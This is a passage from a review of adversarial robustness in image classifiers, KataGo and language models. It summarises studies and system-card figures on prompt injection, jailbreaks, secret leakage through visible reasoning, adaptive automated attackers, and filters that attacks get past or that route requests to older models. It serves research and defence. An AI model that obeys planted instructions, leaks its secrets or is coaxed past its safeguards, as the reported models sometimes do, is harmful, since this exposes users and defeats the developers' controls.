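Using the larger network for the same length of training added 0.9 points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2 points. Adding generated images had a much larger effect. In a separate test with a 40-step PGD attack, ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% after adversarial training on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were generated. The network and the loss were the same in both cases, and the 17-point gain fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs much more data than ordinary accuracy.

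In 2026, the best published scores under AutoAttack are still about 75%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, with 73.71%. According to *VanillaBench*, none of the leaderboard's 98 models for this attack dates from after 2024. This does not prove that progress has stopped, because the leaderboard evidently omits some results and researchers may have moved on to other problems. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% for the same network modified after training, but under a 50-step PGD attack, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

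### Deeper search in Go

Wang and colleagues tested how well deeper search, which needs no change to the weights, protects KataGo from the original cyclic attacker. The networks had not been trained on added ring positions.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but very inefficiently. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, to 10 million visits per move, raised its win rate from 3% to 28% against an attacker that used only 600 visits per move. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. If each further tenfold increase lowered the attacker's win rate by another ten percentage points, the attacker would still win about half its games at a billion visits, where KataGo would take more than four days per move. This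 projection is only a rough guide, because the attacker's 72% win rate at 10 million visits comes from just 50 games, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The figures may also overstate how well search defends against the attack. The attacker was trained against opponents using at most 131,072 visits, and nobody retrained it against KataGo at 10 million. An attacker trained at that depth might win more often, although training it would take a very large amount of computation.

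More search helps so little because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. If a program considered three moves at every turn and followed all of them, about 4,000 positions would let it see 7 moves ahead, and 10 million would let it see 14. KataGo's search is more selective and goes deeper along promising lines, but it relies on the network to pick those lines, and the network evaluates the ring incorrectly. Search corrects this error only if it reaches the capture, or a position close enough to it for the network to detect the danger.

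### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and changed only the amount of computation used to answer.

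In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker wrote that text to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the text with examples of the wrong behaviour, and another let a language model revise its attempt up to 25 times. In most cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers planted instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

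Attack success did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, the model sometimes could not follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7. A little more reasoning made the attack work better, but a lot more made it fail. Extra ability can therefore make a model more vulnerable at first, because it has to understand the attacker's instruction before it can obey it.

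Longer reasoning helped much less against requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that could rephrase its requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, so the answer broke no clear rule, but the automated grader still counted it as a failure. This is a reasonable objection to the measurement, but it also shows a limit of longer reasoning, because more time to apply a rule does not help when the rule is unclear.

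A test with forty human attackers was more realistic. Without knowing how long o1-preview was reasoning, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break it at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. The highest setting thus roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which made attacks more tedious but did not prevent them.

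Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that made the models reason less, and it worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. When a model reasoned for unusually long on an input, the attack was more likely to succeed, apparently because the model got stuck in an unproductive loop. More computation helps on average, but adversaries look for the inputs where it does not.

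Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found a similar pattern. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. It also kept a secret contained in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

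The benefit reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning. The researchers counted a failure if the reasoning contained the secret or the forbidden text, whatever the final answer was. If each token has at least a probability p of being such a failure, the chance of one or more failures in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the tests with planted instructions, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to below 20% by this measure. How much that matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but a planted instruction may do no harm if it appears in the reasoning but the model does not follow it.

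### Why reasoning helps some models more than others

Extra computation seems to help less against attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that in the OpenAI study the success rate of altered images fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning shown. They suggest that extra computation helps only if the model's training already lets it make sense of the attacked input.

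The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, which differed mainly in how much adversarial training they had received. An attacker with full access to the model altered an image, by up to 64/255 per pixel value, until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. To add computation, the researchers inserted a statement of what the image really showed, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated the statement up to five times.

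| Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no statement | Attack steps needed, statement repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The same extra text made the attack about 1.2 times as long for the model without adversarial training and 2.5 times as long for the one with the most. The test was artificial because the prompt contained the right answer, but a test with ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave a similar result. On images altered to fool other models, reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the version with heavy adversarial training but gave no statistically significant gain for the version without it.

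Without that training, even much larger models gained little from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues ran the reasoning test on two models with 72 and 90 billion parameters. Reasoning raised their accuracy on attacked images only from 13% to 18% and from 27% to 27.5%, and neither change was statistically significant. A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters also gained little from thinking for longer until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which it gained significantly.

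The Go results are weak evidence of the same interaction. Deeper search gave KataGo little protection before its nine rounds of adversarial training, but stopped some attackers almost completely afterward.

### Size as a cause or a multiplier

If small size itself made models vulnerable, larger models with the same training should be reliably more robust. The Pythia models are the best test, and the larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining computation did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. Larger models understand more of what an attacker writes, which may offset some of their gains in robustness.

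Size has a more consistent effect with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks lack the capacity to withstand strong attacks. Under the law of robustness, a network likewise must be large enough to be smooth, but training must still make it smooth. The largest gains have come from increasing size, data and adversarial training together. Zaremba and colleagues describe an image classifier with about a billion weights, adversarially trained on about five billion examples, that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best network in the comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, with fewer than 30 million weights, reached 44.4% at the same limit. It is unknown how much of the difference was due to size, because the amount of data also grew.

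Size mostly amplifies the effect of the training method, and only modestly. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples and were better at resisting slightly different attacks, but they required more total computation and their robustness did not improve faster from round to round. The benefit of extra computation at the time of use also depends on training, because reasoning and search rely on what the network has learned to recognise. If the network misreads a ring of stones in Go or an altered image, most of the extra computation starts from the same mistake.

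## Language models in use

Developers change their language models far more often than researchers can run controlled comparisons of architecture and training. Figures on how often attacks succeed come mainly from system cards, which are safety reports that developers release with new models, and from competitions in which many people try to break several models. These figures can show whether released models have become harder to attack, but it is much harder to tell from them which change was responsible.

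### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only instructions hidden in outside material. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3.2% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions had different models, tasks and participants, so their similar averages do not mean that nothing improved between them.

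A low success rate per attempt can also hide a high chance that an attack will eventually succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks chosen by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that attacks almost always fail on some tasks and quickly succeed on others, so the average describes neither group well.

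Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on models from several developers. They take this as a sign of "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures". But the models were also trained in similar ways, first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. As with image classifiers, the transfer of attacks between models suggests a common cause but does not identify it.

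### Successive models on the same test

Gray Swan has built a fixed test from attacks in its competitions that transferred well between models. Several developers helped, as did the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The next table compares pairs of models on this test and on the developers' own tests of hidden instructions. The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

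| Test | What the rate counts | Source of the attacks | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, first 2026 version | Success within 15 attempts | Fixed set | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, first 2026 version | Success within 15 attempts | Fixed set | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, second 2026 version | Success within 15 attempts | Fixed set | Claude Fable 5: 6.5% | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
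| Anthropic, coding | Single attempts, 200 per scenario | Automated attacker trained on earlier models | Claude Opus 4.8: 7.0% | Claude Opus 5: 0.6% |
| Anthropic, web browsing | Single attempts, 10 per scenario | Professional testers | Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Claude Opus 5: 3.7% |
| OpenAI, hidden instructions | Average over queries | Automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.2% |

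The later model did better in every row, though GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5. Other models don't follow this trend. On the browsing test, VentureBeat gives rates of 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, but the later Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7%. Anthropic had reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external test, so either test alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

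The GPT-5.6 models also rank differently in OpenAI's own test than in Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions in OpenAI's test succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed in Gray Swan's test, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

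GPT-6 Sol is the newest OpenAI model with a reported figure here. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a failure rate of 2.87% for hidden instructions. If all three models were measured on the same test, GPT-6 Sol improved only slightly on GPT-5.6 Sol and is much easier to attack than Astra.

Results from different versions of a test are not directly comparable. The second version of Gray Swan's test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although Anthropic had not released a new Opus model. A change in how Anthropic's filters handled requests during the test may also explain part of the rise.

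Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In the first version of the test, Gray Swan attacked Claude models without additional filters, but attacked other companies' models through their public services, which may have included filters. Models attacked during the test's development also tend to score worse, because some of the attacks work particularly well on them. Anthropic therefore leaves these models out of its newer comparison.

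### Low rates under a stronger attacker

Most of the attacks in the table did not adapt to the model being tested. Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding was trained on the 40 test scenarios, but against earlier Claude models, and then ran unchanged against newer ones. Gray Swan has since built a stronger attacker, which was trained on the same scenarios for longer and with more varied attacks. The next table gives Anthropic's September 2026 results for models that reason before they act.

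| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so low attack success rates on the older test did not mean the weakness was gone. Retrained attackers exposed the same problem in KataGo after its repairs.

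Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker had advantages a real one would usually lack. It practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the exact setting and risks detection with every attempt. The 90.9% figure shows that successful attacks are common when someone searches hard enough for them, but it does not measure how often Opus 5 fails in ordinary use.

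Adaptive attacks also did best in a large test of jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Three judge models checked each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

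### Filters around the model

A filter is separate software that checks what enters or leaves a model and can block it. Anthropic uses one kind to look for hidden instructions in outside material before the model acts on them, and another to block dangerous actions that the model is about to take. Ignoring cases where the filter changes what the model does next, the whole system's failure rate is

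system failure rate = model failure rate × share of those failures that the filter misses

Against the stronger attacker, the model failure rate for Opus 5 was 90.9%, and the injection filter reduced the system's failure rate to 18.2%. The filter therefore missed about a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded. It did not change the model's weights, so Opus 5 would still follow about nine in ten of the hidden instructions if an attacker got them past the filter or a product ran the model without it.

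The filter helped Sonnet 5 far less. It reduced the model's rate only from 19.5% to 15.8%, missing about four-fifths of the successful attacks. Perhaps attacks that can fool a more resistant model are also harder for a filter to recognise. A developer can't assume that a filter will catch the same share of attacks on one model as on another.

Repeated attempts further reduce the filter's benefit. With the filter on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5, because it had 200 attempts at each. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, 200 attempts brought the success rate to 78.6% without filters and 57.1% with them.

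Filters can still make a large difference to users. Browsing attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 without filters, but never succeeded when Anthropic turned on both kinds of filter. A system card that reported only the result with filters would make Mythos 5 look as resistant as Sonnet 5, which failed 0.9% of the time without them.

A filter meant to reduce one danger can also increase another. When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter blocks a request to a newer model, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. In July, before Anthropic's coding test included this replacement, the older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was 0.56%. In September, with the replacement included, the rate was 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses.

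The replacement also makes Fable 5.1 hard to judge. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through it, so the 56.9% in the table mostly measures this older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

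Anthropic sells the same weights under two names with different filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair, in which Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and Mythos is for approved organisations. Fable and Mythos can therefore have different jailbreak rates even though their architecture and training are the same.

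Even written instructions to the model can have a similar effect. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests that no attacker had tried to disguise 94.7% of the time by itself and 99.5% of the time with the instructions Anthropic adds in its consumer product.

Independent tests often measure the system as sold. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. This is the right measure for someone worried about misuse, but it doesn't show whether the stronger systems have more resistant networks or better filters.

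### What changed between the models

OpenAI gives the clearest account of a change in training. It attributes Astra's resistance to hidden instructions to more adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which adversarial training greatly reduced successful attacks. But OpenAI's internal test also uses attacks from GPT-Red, so the fall from 3.8% to 0.2% is weak evidence that Astra resists other kinds of attackers.

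The jailbreak results are somewhat better evidence that the training generalised. OpenAI reports improvement against adaptive attackers that it held out of training and that differed considerably from the training attackers. It tested the model without production filters, so better filters cannot explain that improvement. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a separate set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

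Besides adversarial training, OpenAI changed the mix of text used in pretraining and the way it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. To measure how much each change contributed, it would have to train versions of Astra that each leave one out. Astra resists these attacks better, and adversarial training probably helped, but it is unclear how much without those versions.

Anthropic's records make the cause even harder to identify. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds no meaningful differences between the training summary for the November 2026 models and earlier summaries. So the large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could come from different data, more safety training, a new design, or all three.

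Anthropic did vary reasoning while keeping the weights fixed. In the July tests, letting Opus 4.8 reason before acting cut the success rate of coding attacks from 17.4% to 7.0% but raised that of browsing attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Comparing a reasoning model with an older one that answers immediately would mix the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the models.

Developers also decide which tests the public sees. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered hidden instructions in only one setting and with already known attacks, while Anthropic published results for several settings. Both companies have since dropped tests on which their models scored close to the maximum. Dropping them is reasonable because they no longer separate good models from better ones, but it makes long-term progress difficult to follow.

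One of the tested models, GPT-6 Astra, may have an unusual architecture. *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* (Park, 2026) reports that it uses "opaque recurrence", which would mean that the network feeds some internal results back into itself in a form people cannot easily read. This claim rests on one news report, so it is weak evidence for any conclusion about architecture. If the report is right, Astra has a different architecture from GPT-5.6 Sol and failed far less often on the same test. But Astra also had more adversarial training, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to that. To tell whether architecture or training explains the difference, researchers would need to test an ordinary transformer with Astra's training or a recurrent model with Sol's.
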